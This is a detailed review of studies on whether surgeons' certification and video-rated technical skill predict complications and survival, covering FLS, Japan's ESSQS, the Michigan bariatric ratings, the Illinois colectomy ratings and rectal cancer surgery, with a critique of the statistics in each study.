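If the surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct and injures it, the patient may need major repair surgery. *Threefold increased bile duct injury rate is associated with less surgeon experience* (2014) compares the rates of this injury for FLS-certified and uncertified surgeons. The researchers used a large private US insurer's claims for 53,632 keyhole gallbladder removals between July 2009 and December 2010. They matched each surgeon's national identification number to the list of people with FLS certification.

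FLS-certified surgeons had a higher rate of injury than uncertified surgeons, 0.47% compared with 0.14% (P = 0.0013). They had also been in practice for an average of 6.1 years, compared with 20.7 for the others, partly because the American Board of Surgery had made FLS compulsory for new applicants. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether certification helps or harms, because the effect of certification can't be separated from the effect of experience.

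The number of injuries was also small. The certified surgeons caused eight, compared with about two and a half expected at their uncertified colleagues' rate. The 441 certified surgeons did only 1,748 of the operations, about four each, which is too few to compare one certified surgeon with another.

*Bile Duct Injury Prevention Requires a New National Training Paradigm*, an earlier conference report of the same analysis by Schwaitzberg, Scott and colleagues, is more favourable to the exam. No other complication differed between the groups, and the report suggests that FLS seems to make up for inexperience with respect to general complications. But the groups would also have had similar rates of those complications if experience made little difference to them and FLS made none. Schwaitzberg and colleagues argue more convincingly that FLS contains nothing on how to avoid bile duct injury,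 so there was little reason to expect it to prevent one.

### A pass mark that most people clear

Because most candidates pass, certification is a poor predictor even if the underlying scores predict well. *Trends and results of the first 5 years* (2011) reports an overall FLS pass rate of 88%, close to the 90% the exam's designers aimed for. A conference version, *Trends and results of the first five years*, reports a 92% pass rate for the technical tasks alone.

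Pass/fail grading puts a candidate who barely passed in the same category as the best in the country. If technical scores correlated 0.5 with surgeons' later results, and both followed a bell curve, a pass/fail grade with 92% passing would correlate only about 0.27 with those results. In practice the correlation would be even lower, because candidates who fail can practise and try again. Almost every new general surgeon in the United States eventually gets a certificate, so having one can predict little about how their results will differ.

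Training towards the pass mark also narrows the spread of simulator scores. By the end of Sroka's trial, the trained residents averaged 95.1 on the simulator with a standard deviation of 4, compared with 23 in the control group. But the trained residents' operating scores were almost as spread out as before they trained (a standard deviation of 1.9, compared with 2.0).

Certification could still be worthwhile if it stops people from operating before they are ready. Showing that it does would require patient outcomes for people who failed and operated anyway, but a compulsory exam is designed to stop them from operating. Exam scores would provide a better test of prediction than certification status. Technical scores varied widely in the first five years, with a mean of 525 and a standard deviation of 117, and the bile duct study showed that researchers can link surgeons' exam records to insurance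 claims.

### Japan's exam on a real operation

The Japan Society for Endoscopic Surgery began a very different exam, the Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System, in 2004. *Impact of the endoscopic surgical skill qualification system on conversion to laparotomy* (Goto, Watanabe and colleagues, 2024) describes the current rules. Candidates must have experience of keyhole surgery, have attended the society's seminars and have at least two years of practice after basic surgical certification. They then submit an unedited video of a real operation, which for bowel surgeons is the removal of a cancer from the lower colon or the top of the rectum. Two or more judges score the video without knowing whose it is.

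*Clinical impact of Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System (ESSQS)* (Akagi, Endo and colleagues, 2020) lists what the judges look for. Some criteria apply to any operation: the set-up, the surgeon's independence, how well the surgeon displays the tissue, correct recognition of the anatomy, and teamwork. Others cover the steps of the particular operation. The criteria include several things that Fried said the box trainer leaves out.

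The judges' agreement was 0.31 in the first year, but it improved after the society revised the criteria and held meetings to align the judges. The society passed 537 of the 1,114 surgeons (48%) it assessed over four years. Akagi and colleagues wrote that the rate had stayed near that level, whereas Goto and colleagues put it at 20% to 30% a year. The two estimates may cover different specialties. Goto and colleagues also say that fewer than 10% of Japan's general surgeons hold the certificate.

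Pass-or-fail results don't record differences in skill among those who pass or among those who fail. This limits both FLS certification, which few people fail, and the Japanese certificate, which only a small group earns. The Japanese exam at least allows researchers to compare certified and uncertified surgeons, because many practising surgeons lack the certificate. The fairest comparison would be between candidates who passed and candidates who failed. Akagi and colleagues cite earlier work in which those who passed had fewer complications, but give no figures. The larger studies compare certified surgeons with everyone else, including surgeons who never applied.

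### Certified surgeons and rectal cancer

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the EnSSURE study, which collected records of keyhole operations for stage II and III rectal cancer at 56 Japanese hospitals between 2014 and 2016. In the main analysis, *Impact of Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification on Laparoscopic Resections for Rectal Cancer* (Ichikawa, Homma and colleagues, 2022), operations were safer when a certified surgeon took part as operator or supervisor.

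In *Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System*, Kiyozumi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023) compared 399 patients whose operation had a certified surgeon assisting or advising with 399 similar patients whose operation did not. Severe complications, which need at least a further procedure such as draining an abscess, followed 8.0% of operations with a certified supervisor and 13.3% of those without (P = 0.016). Average blood loss was 68 ml with a certified supervisor and 98 ml without.

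Sawada, Akagi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the advantage of surgeons certified by the endoscopic surgical skill*, compared results only for low anterior resection, in which the surgeon removes part of the rectum and rejoins the bowel. This is harder than the operations that candidates submit for the exam, so the study tests whether certification predicts results in work that the judges did not see. Among 285 matched pairs, severe complications followed 10.5% of operations with a certified surgeon in any role and 17.9% of those without (P = 0.01). Operations with a certified surgeon also had fewer leaks from the join (6.0% vs 9.5%), fewer reoperations (4.6% vs 6.7%) and higher five-year survival (88.1% vs 85.9%), but none of these three differences was statistically significant.

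### What propensity matching can and cannot correct

Kiyozumi's and Sawada's groups both used propensity score matching. A statistical model estimates each patient's probability of having a certified surgeon take part, based on recorded facts such as age, weight, general health and the stage and position of the tumour. The researchers then pair each patient who had no certified surgeon with a patient who had one and whose estimated probability was nearly the same. If the model is good, the two sets of patients are similar on all the recorded facts, as they would be after random assignment.

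Sawada and colleagues started with 1,487 operations that had a certified surgeon and 322 that did not. Before matching, the patients of certified surgeons were more likely to have had chemotherapy or radiotherapy before surgery (22% compared with 12%) and to have tumours low in the rectum. Matching removed these differences, as well as differences in the hospital's type and number of cases.

Like risk adjustment, matching cannot correct for anything the hospitals did not record. Sawada's matching variables do not include a narrow pelvis or a tumour stuck to its surroundings, either of which makes the operation harder and may affect which surgeon does it. They also leave out the surgeon's experience. Surgeons must have done a good deal of keyhole surgery to sit the exam, so the certified surgeons had probably done more of these operations than the others.

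A patient choosing a surgeon could rely on a certificate that reflected only the surgeon's experience, because it would still predict better results. But the judges' scores would then add no information beyond the number of operations the surgeon had done, and the certificate would be weak evidence that rated skill protects patients.

Sawada and colleagues matched patients on choices that surgeons make themselves, partly during the operation: whether to make a temporary stoma, how many lymph nodes to try to remove, and whether to free the upper bend of the colon. If certified surgeons get better results partly by making better choices, this matching hides some of their advantage.

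Results from the same study, reported by Goto and colleagues, suggest that some of the difference between the groups may come from the patients. They studied conversions, in which the surgeon switches from keyhole to open surgery, and grouped them by reason. Technical conversions, which followed problems such as bleeding or a poor view, occurred in 0.5% of operations with a certified surgeon and 4.1% of those without. The adjusted odds were 6.3 times as high without a certified surgeon (3.0 to 13.1), as one would expect if the certificate reflects skill.

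The other conversions happened because the tumour turned out to be too large or had spread into other organs. Their adjusted odds were 4.5 times as high without a certified surgeon (2.0 to 9.9), even though certification should make much less difference here, because a surgeon's skill does not change the size of a tumour. Part of the difference may be because skilled surgeons can deal with larger tumours through the ports. The rest may be because uncertified teams had patients with more difficult tumours, or were quicker to give up on keyhole surgery. There were only 27 such conversions, too few to tell these explanations apart.

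### Who operates and who supervises

The EnSSURE comparisons so far describe teams. Comparisons of certified and uncertified operators come closer to testing whether a surgeon's own exam result predicts their patients' outcomes. One example is *Impact of Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System‐certified surgeons as operators* (Kojo, Yamanashi and colleagues, 2024). The largest such comparison, by Akagi and colleagues, used a national database that covers more than 95% of surgery in Japan. The study included 41,239 keyhole low anterior resections from 2014 to 2016, of which certified surgeons performed 31%.

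Certification made little difference there. After risk adjustment, the odds ratio for any complication was 1.03 (0.97 to 1.09) when a certified surgeon operated. The odds ratio for death was 0.88, with a wide interval (0.59 to 1.30) because only 132 patients died. Leaks were slightly less common (0.93, 0.86 to 1.00), and blocked or sluggish bowels were more common (1.27, 1.13 to 1.42). Akagi and colleagues suggest that certified surgeons took on more advanced cancers and removed more tissue, but the database does not record how much tissue surgeons removed.

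In 50,654 partial stomach removals from the same database, leaks were less common when a certified surgeon operated (0.84, 0.72 to 0.96). Overall complication rates again did not differ.

The database results and the EnSSURE results could both be right. The database identified only the operator, so an uncertified surgeon with a certified one at the table counted as uncertified. If much of the benefit comes from having a certified surgeon in the room, as Kiyozumi's results suggest, counting cases this way would shrink the difference between the groups. Certification would then predict the team's results better than those of the certified surgeon. Alternatively, the EnSSURE teams without a certified surgeon, which did only 18% of the low anterior resections, may have differed from the rest in ways that matching on hospital type and volume did not capture.

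## Do weight-loss surgeons who score higher on video have fewer complications?

The Japanese exam reduces the judges' opinion of a video to a pass or a fail. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) kept the ratings as numbers and compared them with the complication rates of the surgeons in the videos. They studied keyhole gastric bypass, a weight-loss (bariatric) operation in which the surgeon seals off the top of the stomach to leave a small pouch, then joins the pouch directly to the middle part of the small intestine.

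Twenty surgeons in the Michigan Bariatric Surgery Collaborative, a statewide group of hospitals that pools its results to improve them, each submitted one video of themselves doing a bypass. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated each video with a modified OSATS. According to Medical Xpress' *Skill ratings predict which surgeons perform safer surgeries* (2013), a University of Michigan press release, the raters scored gentleness, time and motion, instrument handling, flow of the operation, tissue exposure and overall skill. A score of 1 meant the skill expected of a chief resident, who is finishing general surgical training, and 5 meant that of a master surgeon. The surgeons' average scores ranged from 2.6 to 4.8.

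The outcomes came from the collaborative's externally audited registry, which held records of 10,343 patients. Birkmeyer and colleagues adjusted each surgeon's complication rate for the patients' risks. Complications included leaks, blocked bowels, infections, bleeding, blood clots, and heart, lung and kidney problems, according to the review *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*. The table compares the five lowest-rated surgeons with the five highest-rated. Its figures for surgical-site and lung complications come from the Los Angeles Times article *In weight-loss surgery, skill matters. A lot* (2013).

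| Outcome | Bottom quartile of skill | Top quartile of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Complication at the surgical site | 4.6% | 1.04% |
| Lung complication | 3.91% | 0.71% |
| Reoperation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Operating time | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

The lowest-rated surgeons had 93 more patients per 1,000 with a complication than the highest-rated surgeons. The gap in lung complications is surprising, because these surgeons operate on the stomach, not the lungs. The lowest-rated surgeons' longer operations may explain part of it, since longer surgery raises the risk of clots that travel to the lungs.

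Neither long experience nor a fellowship (extra specialist training) distinguished the best surgeons from the rest. Birkmeyer told Reames (2013), in *Technical Skill and Surgical Outcomes*, that this did not surprise him. He said that surgeons stop improving by their mid-40s and that the average participant was between 45 and 50, so any early advantage from a fellowship would have worn off.

### Twenty surgeons, not ten thousand patients

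The 10,343 patients make each surgeon's complication rate fairly precise, but the study rated the skill of only 20 surgeons. With five surgeons in each quartile, one surgeon can account for much of the difference between quartiles. If four of the bottom five had a complication rate of 10.6%, the fifth had a rate of 30%, and all five had equal numbers of patients, the group's rate would be 14.5%, the rate that Birkmeyer and colleagues found.

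Statisticians allow for patients sharing a surgeon by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per surgeon and ρ is the share of the variation in complications that lies between surgeons. Here m is about 517. If ρ were 1%, the divisor would be about 6.2, and the 10,343 patients would provide as much information about skill as roughly 1,700 patients who each had a different surgeon. Doubling the number of patients per surgeon would raise that figure only to about 1,800, while doubling the number of surgeons would double it. A P value calculated as if all 10,343 patients were independent is therefore too small.

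The comparison of death rates is the weakest, because so few patients died. The bottom five surgeons' death rate of 0.26% would mean about seven deaths if they had treated a quarter of all the patients. They probably treated fewer, because they did about a third as many bypasses a year as the top five. The top five's rate of 0.05% would mean two or three deaths at most, so one or two more would have greatly changed the fivefold ratio.

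The 20 surgeons were also volunteers, out of 63 who did the operation in Michigan. Birkmeyer told Reames that persuading surgeons to join was the hardest part of the study, since sending in a video for colleagues to rate "is threatening at multiple levels". Each surgeon chose which operation to send, so if most sent a good one, the ratings measure how well they can operate rather than how well they usually do. One video per surgeon is a small sample, but the random error this adds to the ratings usually makes a difference between groups look smaller, so it is not a reason to doubt the link.

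Many of the operations probably took place before the surgeons made their videos, since at the volumes the Los Angeles Times gives, 20 surgeons would need about five years to do 10,343 bypasses. If so, the ratings were associated with past results as much as future ones, and "predict", the word in the press release, is a little strong. The difference would hardly matter if surgeons' skill is as stable in mid-career as Birkmeyer believes.

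Dlouhy, Rao and colleagues (2014) accepted the result in *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, a letter to the journal three months later, but pointed out that surgeons do a gastric bypass in a fairly standard way, so the finding might not hold for other kinds of surgery. Birkmeyer had already told Reames that this was an open question, and the collaborative's own follow-up studies soon gave good reason to ask it.

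### Weight loss and illness after a year

Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016), in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, reused the 20 surgeons' ratings to see whether patients of better-rated surgeons were healthier a year after a bypass. They had one-year data for 3,631 patients.

Weight loss did not differ significantly with surgeons' skill ratings. Patients of the top-rated surgeons lost 67.2% of their excess weight and patients of the bottom-rated surgeons lost 68.5% (P = 0.86). Sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, resolved in 62.6% and 62.0% of those who had it, and high blood pressure in 47.1% and 45.4%. Diabetes resolved in 72.8% of the top-rated surgeons' diabetic patients and 78.8% of the bottom-rated surgeons' (P = 0.01), the opposite of what would be expected if greater skill improved outcomes.

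The diabetes and complications results both come from comparing the same two groups of five surgeons. Anyone who discounts the diabetes result because the groups are so small should discount the complications result somewhat as well. The gap in complications was much larger, so more of it would remain after the discount.

Scally and colleagues suggest that factors other than operative skill drive the long-term results. This is plausible for a bypass. Leaks and bleeds depend on how well the surgeon made the joins, but weight loss probably depends mostly on the new route that food takes, which less skilled surgeons can also create. Peer ratings may therefore help predict complications in the month after surgery but not long-term results.

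### Sleeve gastrectomy

In a sleeve gastrectomy, the surgeon turns the stomach into a narrow tube and leaves the intestine alone. Many of the Michigan surgeons did both bypasses and sleeves, so *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) could check whether the bypass ratings also predicted complications after a sleeve.

Surgeons with higher bypass ratings did not have fewer complications in sleeve operations. Complications followed 5.7% of sleeve operations by the five highest-rated surgeons, 6.4% of those by the middle ten and 5.5% of those by the bottom five (P = 0.13). *Surgical skill not equal across weight loss surgeries*, a Reuters Health report published by Fox News, puts the number of operations at nearly 7,700 and the reoperation rate at 1.1% for every skill level. Readmissions were slightly more common for the top group (3.8%) than for the bottom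 group (3.1%). The top group was still faster, taking 76 minutes for a sleeve operation compared with 88 for the bottom group.

Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019) next rated surgeons on the sleeve itself, in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*. Twenty-five surgeons submitted unedited sleeve videos, and their ratings ranged from 2.73 to 4.60, nearly as wide a range as for the bypass. The correlation between a surgeon's rating and overall complication rate was 0.213 (P = 0.303). Taken at face value, this means that higher-rated surgeons had slightly more complications. With 25 surgeons, the confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.56, which is compatible with a weak protective effect of skill but not a strong one.

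Some individual complications, however, were less common among patients of the top-rated surgeons. Bleeding followed 0.85% of operations by the top quartile and 1.27% of those by the bottom quartile. The rates were 0.13% and 0.3% for blocked stomachs or bowels, and 0.24% and 0.92% for reoperations. These are the problems one would most expect a surgeon's technique to affect. They are also rare, so they could differ between the groups without changing the overall rate much. But because several complications were compared, the difference in blockages (P = 0.017) could well be due to chance. The difference in reoperations (P < 0.0001) is more convincing, although each quartile had only about six surgeons.

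A second kind of score gave a similar result. In *Peer Assessment of Operative Videos with Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2020), at least ten peers judged how each of 30 surgeons carried out nine steps of the operation, such as where the surgeon placed the stapler and how wide the sleeve was. Surgeons did between 49.1% and 82.9% of the steps in the way their peers thought best. Surgical complications followed 1.54% of operations by the top quartile and 2.75% of those by the bottom quartile, an odds ratio of 0.56 (0.35 to 0.88). Reoperation rates were 0.37% and 0.91%. This score reflects the surgeon's choice of technique as well as skill, so the study does not exactly repeat the earlier test. If the relation is real, top-quartile surgeons have about 12 fewer surgical complications per 1,000 patients than bottom-quartile surgeons.

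### Surgeons who overrate themselves

The surgeons who sent in sleeve videos also rated their own videos. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings*, divided each surgeon's self-rating by the peers' rating. The six surgeons with the highest ratios averaged 1.58, meaning they rated themselves 58% higher than their peers did, on average. The six with the lowest averaged 0.94.

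Surgeons who overrated their own skill had complication rates similar to other surgeons' after sleeve operations. But leaks followed 0.65% of the overraters' gastric bypass operations and 0.27% of the others' (P = 0.018). Varban and colleagues suggest that video could be used to identify surgeons who lack self-awareness and would benefit from coaching.

However, the overraters' extra leaks may come from lower skill and have little to do with self-awareness. The ratio of self-rating to peer rating can be high because the self-rating is high or because the peer rating is low, and the overraters did have lower peer scores (2.98 compared with 3.79). Separating the two explanations would require comparing surgeons with the same peer rating but different self-ratings, and 25 surgeons are too few for that.

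If lower skill is the explanation, ratings of a sleeve video helped predict bypass leaks, even though ratings of a bypass video had not helped predict sleeve complications.

### Why the two operations might differ

Varban and colleagues think the two operations call for partly different skills. According to the Fox News report, a bypass needs more sewing and a sleeve more dissection (separating tissue). A surgeon could therefore be good at one and ordinary at the other. That would explain why bypass ratings did not predict complications after sleeves, but not why sleeve ratings did not correlate with overall complications either.

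The difficulty of the operation could explain both results. *What Makes Bariatric Operations Difficult* surveyed 70 surgeons and residents, who considered the sleeve relatively easy, the bypass the hardest of the operations, and stitching inside the abdomen the hardest part of any operation. If nearly every trained surgeon can make a sound sleeve, differences in skill will not show up in patients' outcomes. The self-rating study fits this explanation, since the group with lower peer scores had worse outcomes only after the harder operation.

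Difficulty does not fully explain why sleeve ratings were associated with reoperations after sleeves in 2019, while bypass ratings were not associated with them in 2016. This suggests that a video of one operation at least partly measures skill specific to that operation, which fits Varban's view that each procedure needs its own rating. It also weakens the case for using a single video as a general measure of a surgeon, though two studies with 20 and 25 surgeons cannot settle the question.

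Low complication rates only partly explain the sleeve results. Sleeve patients had complications about as often as the best bypass surgeons' patients, so there was less harm for skill to prevent. Bleeding and blockage are rare enough that a modest effect on them could be missed. But at a rate of around 6%, the 7,700 sleeve operations in 2016 produced about 460 complications, enough to reveal a threefold difference between the groups if there had been one.

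A newer study from outside Michigan casts doubt on whether raters can tell from video which operations were followed by complications. DuCoin (2025), in *Bariatric Surgeons Are Unable to Predict Complications Based on Surgical Video*, summarises work by Ballo and colleagues, who showed specialist surgeons 25 videos of robotic sleeve operations, 13 of which had complications afterwards. The viewers correctly judged whether there had been a complication 47.3% of the time, slightly worse than the 52% they would have got by always answering yes. They expected more complications from surgeons they gave low GEARS scores, but in these 25 cases those surgeons did not have more.

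This contradicts the 2013 result less directly than it appears to. Even a surgeon with a 14.5% complication rate has no complication in most operations, so a viewer could judge skill perfectly and still do badly at guessing the outcomes of single cases. That is harder than ranking surgeons over hundreds of patients. Still, if most sleeve complications leave no visible trace in the video, raters have little evidence for predicting them.

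The first finding, from 2013, may also have been too large. The odds of a complication were about 3.1 times as high for surgeons in the bottom quartile as for those in the top. Chance can push a small study's result well above or below the truth, and the results it pushes up are the ones that look striking, so later studies tend to find smaller effects.

Dutch data suggest how large a gap in complications between surgeons is plausible. Bruinsma, Nienhuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in outcomes after metabolic bariatric surgery*, analysed 30,610 weight-loss operations by 144 surgeons in 19 hospitals. Differences between surgeons accounted for only 1.2% of the variation in severe complications, and differences between hospitals for 2.7%. On the log-odds scale that such models use, 1.2% corresponds to a standard deviation between surgeons of about 0.20. If surgeons follow a bell curve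 on that scale, the averages of the top and bottom quarters are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, or 0.5. The odds of a severe complication would then be roughly 1.7 times (e^0.5) as high for the worst quarter of surgeons as for the best.

So even a skill rating that ranked Dutch surgeons exactly by their true results would give an odds ratio of only about 1.7 between the quartiles. If the differences between hospitals were also perfectly correlated with skill, the ratio would be about 2.5. The Michigan rating came from one video and was certainly imperfect, yet its odds ratio was higher than both.

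Michigan surgeons may have differed more from one another than Dutch ones. Dutch guidelines require each hospital to do at least 200 of these operations a year and to have at least two dedicated surgeons, which probably prevents the weakest results. Bruinsma and colleagues also counted only severe complications and mixed different operations. These differences could explain part of why the Michigan gap was larger, but the true gap for bypass was probably smaller than threefold. Rating bypass videos from a new group of surgeons would show how much smaller, but none of the Michigan follow-ups did this.

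## Does the link hold in bowel and cancer surgery?

Dlouhy and colleagues doubted that the Michigan bypass result would carry over to other operations. Bowel surgery is a good test because skill has more room to affect the results. About a fifth of patients have a complication after a colectomy, the removal of part of the colon, compared with about 6% after a sleeve gastrectomy in Michigan. Surgeons' skill may also vary more than it does among weight-loss specialists, because many who do colectomies are generalists with no formal training in keyhole surgery.

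### Seventeen surgeons in Illinois

A 2020 study from Illinois closely followed the Michigan design. Seventeen surgeons from 11 hospitals each sent in one video of a keyhole right hemicolectomy, in which the surgeon removes the right side of the colon and joins the small intestine to the rest. At least ten peers and two surgeons with expertise in rating video scored each one without knowing who was operating, after watching a sample video that illustrated different levels of skill. The scoring sheet combined general items, like those in OSATS, with items for particular steps, such as freeing the bend of the colon near the liver. The surgeons' average scores ranged from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 5.

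The outcomes came from the American College of Surgeons' national registry, which tracks patients for 30 days after surgery. After risk adjustment, the complication rate for colectomies was 20.6% for the four lowest-rated surgeons and 15.5% for the five highest-rated (P = 0.03). The reoperation rates were 7.2% and 4.7%. Deaths, readmissions and wound infections did not differ significantly. Across all 17 surgeons, the correlation between score and complication rate was −0.54, with a wide confidence interval (about −0.81 to −0.08) because there were so few surgeons. The correlation was stronger for complications that poor technique could plausibly cause than for the others.

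The odds of a complication were 1.4 times as high for the lowest-rated group as for the highest-rated group. This is much smaller than the threefold difference in Michigan and closer to what one would expect from the Dutch data on weight-loss surgery.

Two features of the design weaken the claim that the scores predict outcomes. The registry data cover January 2014 to June 2016, and the surgeons joined between March and September 2016, so most of the operations probably took place before the videos were recorded. Also, only 12 of the 17 surgeons were the main operator in their own video. In the other five, the raters were at least partly scoring someone else, presumably a trainee. The researchers argue that this would only add noise and that the link was strong enough to detect despite it.

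### What "26% of the variation" means

The researchers' main result is that skill scores accounted for 25.8% of the variation in 17 surgeons' adjusted complication rates after colectomy. Those rates averaged 18.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. The 25.8% describes differences between surgeons' rates, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of what happens to patients depends on the surgeon's technical skill.

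Patients' outcomes vary far more than surgeons' complication rates, because each patient either has a complication or doesn't. When 18% of patients have one, the variance between patients is 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.148. The variance between surgeons' rates is 0.032², or about 0.001. Differences between surgeons therefore account for about 0.7% of the variation in patients' outcomes, and the skill score explains a quarter of that, or just under 0.2%. The rest comes from the patients' age and illnesses, the difficulty of the operation, care on the ward and chance.

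A share this small can still matter. In the same data, surgeons who scored one point higher had about three fewer complications per 100 colectomies. But the 26% is very uncertain. Squaring the ends of the correlation's confidence interval gives a range from less than 1% to about 66%.

### One set of estimates used twice

The four lowest-rated surgeons did only 26 of the 1,120 colectomies, six or seven each in two and a half years, while the five highest-rated did 642. At a complication rate of 20.6%, the lowest-rated surgeons' 26 patients would have had about five complications. Five out of 26 is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 39%, yet the researchers report a much narrower interval for this group, 17.7% to 23.4%.

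The interval is so narrow because the rates come from a statistical model. Since some participants had done few operations, the researchers modelled each surgeon's ratio of observed to expected complications using all 43,841 operations, of every kind, by surgeons in the state's quality-improvement collaborative. They then applied shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards the average when a surgeon has few patients. If 2% of the variation in complications lies between surgeons, an estimate based on six or seven colectomies would give 12% of the weight to the surgeon's own record and 88% to the average. A model of colectomies alone could hardly have placed these four surgeons so far above the average.

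If the model gave each surgeon a single ratio for all operations, the surgeon's calculated colectomy rate would be that ratio times the average colectomy rate, and the calculated rate for all operations would be the same ratio times the average for all operations. The two sets of rates would then differ only by a constant factor. The published rates fit this pattern almost exactly.

| Outcome | Lowest-rated surgeons: colectomy ÷ all operations | Middle group | Highest-rated surgeons |
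|---|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 20.6 ÷ 9.4 = 2.2 | 18.3 ÷ 8.2 = 2.2 | 15.5 ÷ 6.9 = 2.2 |
| Reoperation | 7.2 ÷ 3.4 = 2.1 | 5.3 ÷ 2.5 = 2.1 | 4.7 ÷ 2.2 = 2.1 |
| Readmission | 11.3 ÷ 6.7 = 1.7 | 9.8 ÷ 5.8 = 1.7 | 9.8 ÷ 5.8 = 1.7 |

For each of the eight outcomes, the correlation with skill for colectomies is also within 0.03 of the correlation for all operations. According to a note to the results, the colectomy rates are based on 7,512 colectomies, which suggests a separate model, but separate models would be very unlikely to produce such constant ratios.

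This matters because the researchers claim to be the first to show that a surgeon's skill in one operation is associated with their results in others. The correlation for all operations can't confirm the one for colectomies if both rest on the same estimates. The data also can't show which operations produced the link. Of the 505 operations by the lowest-rated surgeons, 479 were not colectomies, so their "colectomy" rate probably reflects mostly their other work. The best test would correlate the colectomy scores with complications after other operations alone, using a model that leaves out colectomies. The researchers analysed the other operations separately but did not show the results.

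The study therefore supports a looser claim, that surgeons who were rated higher on one colectomy video had fewer complications across their whole practice. That would be useful if true, but the Michigan group found no such link between surgeons' ratings on bypass videos and their complication rates in sleeve operations.

### Scoring each operation

Researchers in Michigan and Illinois used one video to represent all of a surgeon's work. Others have scored the video of each operation and compared the score with that patient's outcome.

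*Laparoscopic colorectal surgery outcomes improved after national training program*, by Hanna, Mackenzie and colleagues, describes Lapco, an English scheme that gave specialist bowel surgeons supervised training in keyhole surgery. The surgeons were already consultants, the most senior grade, and had to pass an assessment of their videos before they could operate independently. Mackenzie, Ni and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical validity of consultant technical skills assessment*, studied 171 videos from 85 of them. Two assessors scored each video without knowing who was operating, and 44 videos fell below the pass mark of 2.7.

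Complications followed 25% of the operations that failed and 8.7% of those that passed (P = 0.005). These percentages correspond to 11 patients with complications in each group, and an odds ratio of about 3.5 (interval about 1.4 to 8.8). The test identified riskier operations, but half of the patients with complications had an operation that passed.

With 85 surgeons and about two videos each, no single surgeon could have much influence on the result. The score also seems to measure more than experience. Surgeons with higher scores had done about as many keyhole bowel operations as the others (a median of 37 compared with 40), but had done twice as many structured training operations (18 compared with 9).

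However, surgeons chose which videos to submit, and they could have known which patients had done badly. A surgeon with 18 training operations had more to choose from than one with nine, and may have found it easier to leave out an operation that went wrong. This could produce some of the association even if the scores did not predict outcomes.

A study of rectal cancer avoided most of this selection by using recordings from two randomised trials. The operation was total mesorectal excision, which removes the rectum inside its envelope of fatty tissue. The surgeon has to follow the mesorectal fascia, a thin layer around the outside of this envelope, because cutting inside it can leave cancer behind. Curtis's doctoral thesis, *Application of intraoperative quality assurance to laparoscopic total mesorectal excision surgery*, describes a scoring tool for this operation. The tool divides the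 dissection into three parts and scores each from 1 to 4 on exposure, execution, errors and the end product, for a total between 12 and 48.

A researcher who had already analysed 1,500 hours of bowel surgery scored 176 operations from 385 hours of unedited video. A second assessor's scores agreed closely with the first's (0.89). The surgeons in both trials had been approved in advance, but the scores still ranged from 25 to 48.

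The researchers then divided the surgeons into quartiles by average score. Within 30 days, 23% of the top quartile's patients had a complication, compared with 50% of the bottom quartile's. But the middle half had the highest rate, 55%. If skill steadily reduced complications, the middle half's rate should have been between the other two.

The top quartile had seven complications in 30 operations, which is consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 42%. The journal article reports 34 surgeons, while the thesis reports 48 for the same 176 operations. Even if there were only 34, surgeons in the top and bottom quartiles averaged only about three or four operations each, while those in the middle half averaged nearly seven. Averages based on fewer operations vary more by chance, so some surgeons may have ended up in the top or bottom quartile because they had so few videos.

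Scoring the same operation that produced the outcome also makes cause and effect harder to separate. A narrow pelvis or scarred tissue can make a good surgeon look clumsy and also raise the patient's risk. The median score was 43 for the easiest operations and 36 for the hardest, although the top quartile's patients had lower and more advanced tumours. The researchers accept that their design cannot establish predictive validity.

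### Clean specimens and long-term survival

The most immediate way to check whether a surgeon has left cancer behind is to examine the specimen. In the rectal trials, pathologists who did not know the scores found that the surgeon had followed the correct layer in 93% of the top quartile's operations, 89% of the middle half's and 59% of the bottom quartile's. Only the bottom quartile stood out here, whereas for complications it was only the top quartile. The result is plausible, but the test was partly circular because one of the items the video rater scored was the end product of the dissection, which is much the same thing that the pathologists judged.

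Surgeons also remove lymph nodes near the tumour, and pathologists examine them to see whether the cancer has spread. In Mackenzie and colleagues' study, operations that passed yielded a median of 18 nodes, compared with 13 for those that failed. The rectal study found no difference in the number of nodes.

It also found no clear difference in recurrence or survival. Disease-free survival was 70% in the top quartile, 78% in the middle half and 74% in the bottom quartile (P = 0.63). Overall survival was higher in the top quartile, 96.6% compared with 87.5%, but that is roughly one death compared with four. The groups are too small to rule out a real benefit. The top quartile also had longer follow-up, a median of 4.1 years compared with 2.3, so their patients' cancers had more time to come back.

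A colon cancer study by Brajcich and colleagues, described in Stenger (2020), *Surgical Technical Skill and Long-Term Survival After Surgery for Colon Cancer*, drew on the same Illinois video programme and reported a far larger difference. They ranked 15 surgeons by skill score, divided them into thirds and followed 609 of their patients who had keyhole colectomies. Five-year survival was 79% for patients of the top third, 55% for the middle third and 60% for the bottom third. After adjustment for patient characteristics, the top third's patients died at 0.31 times the rate of the bottom third's (0.18 to 0.54).

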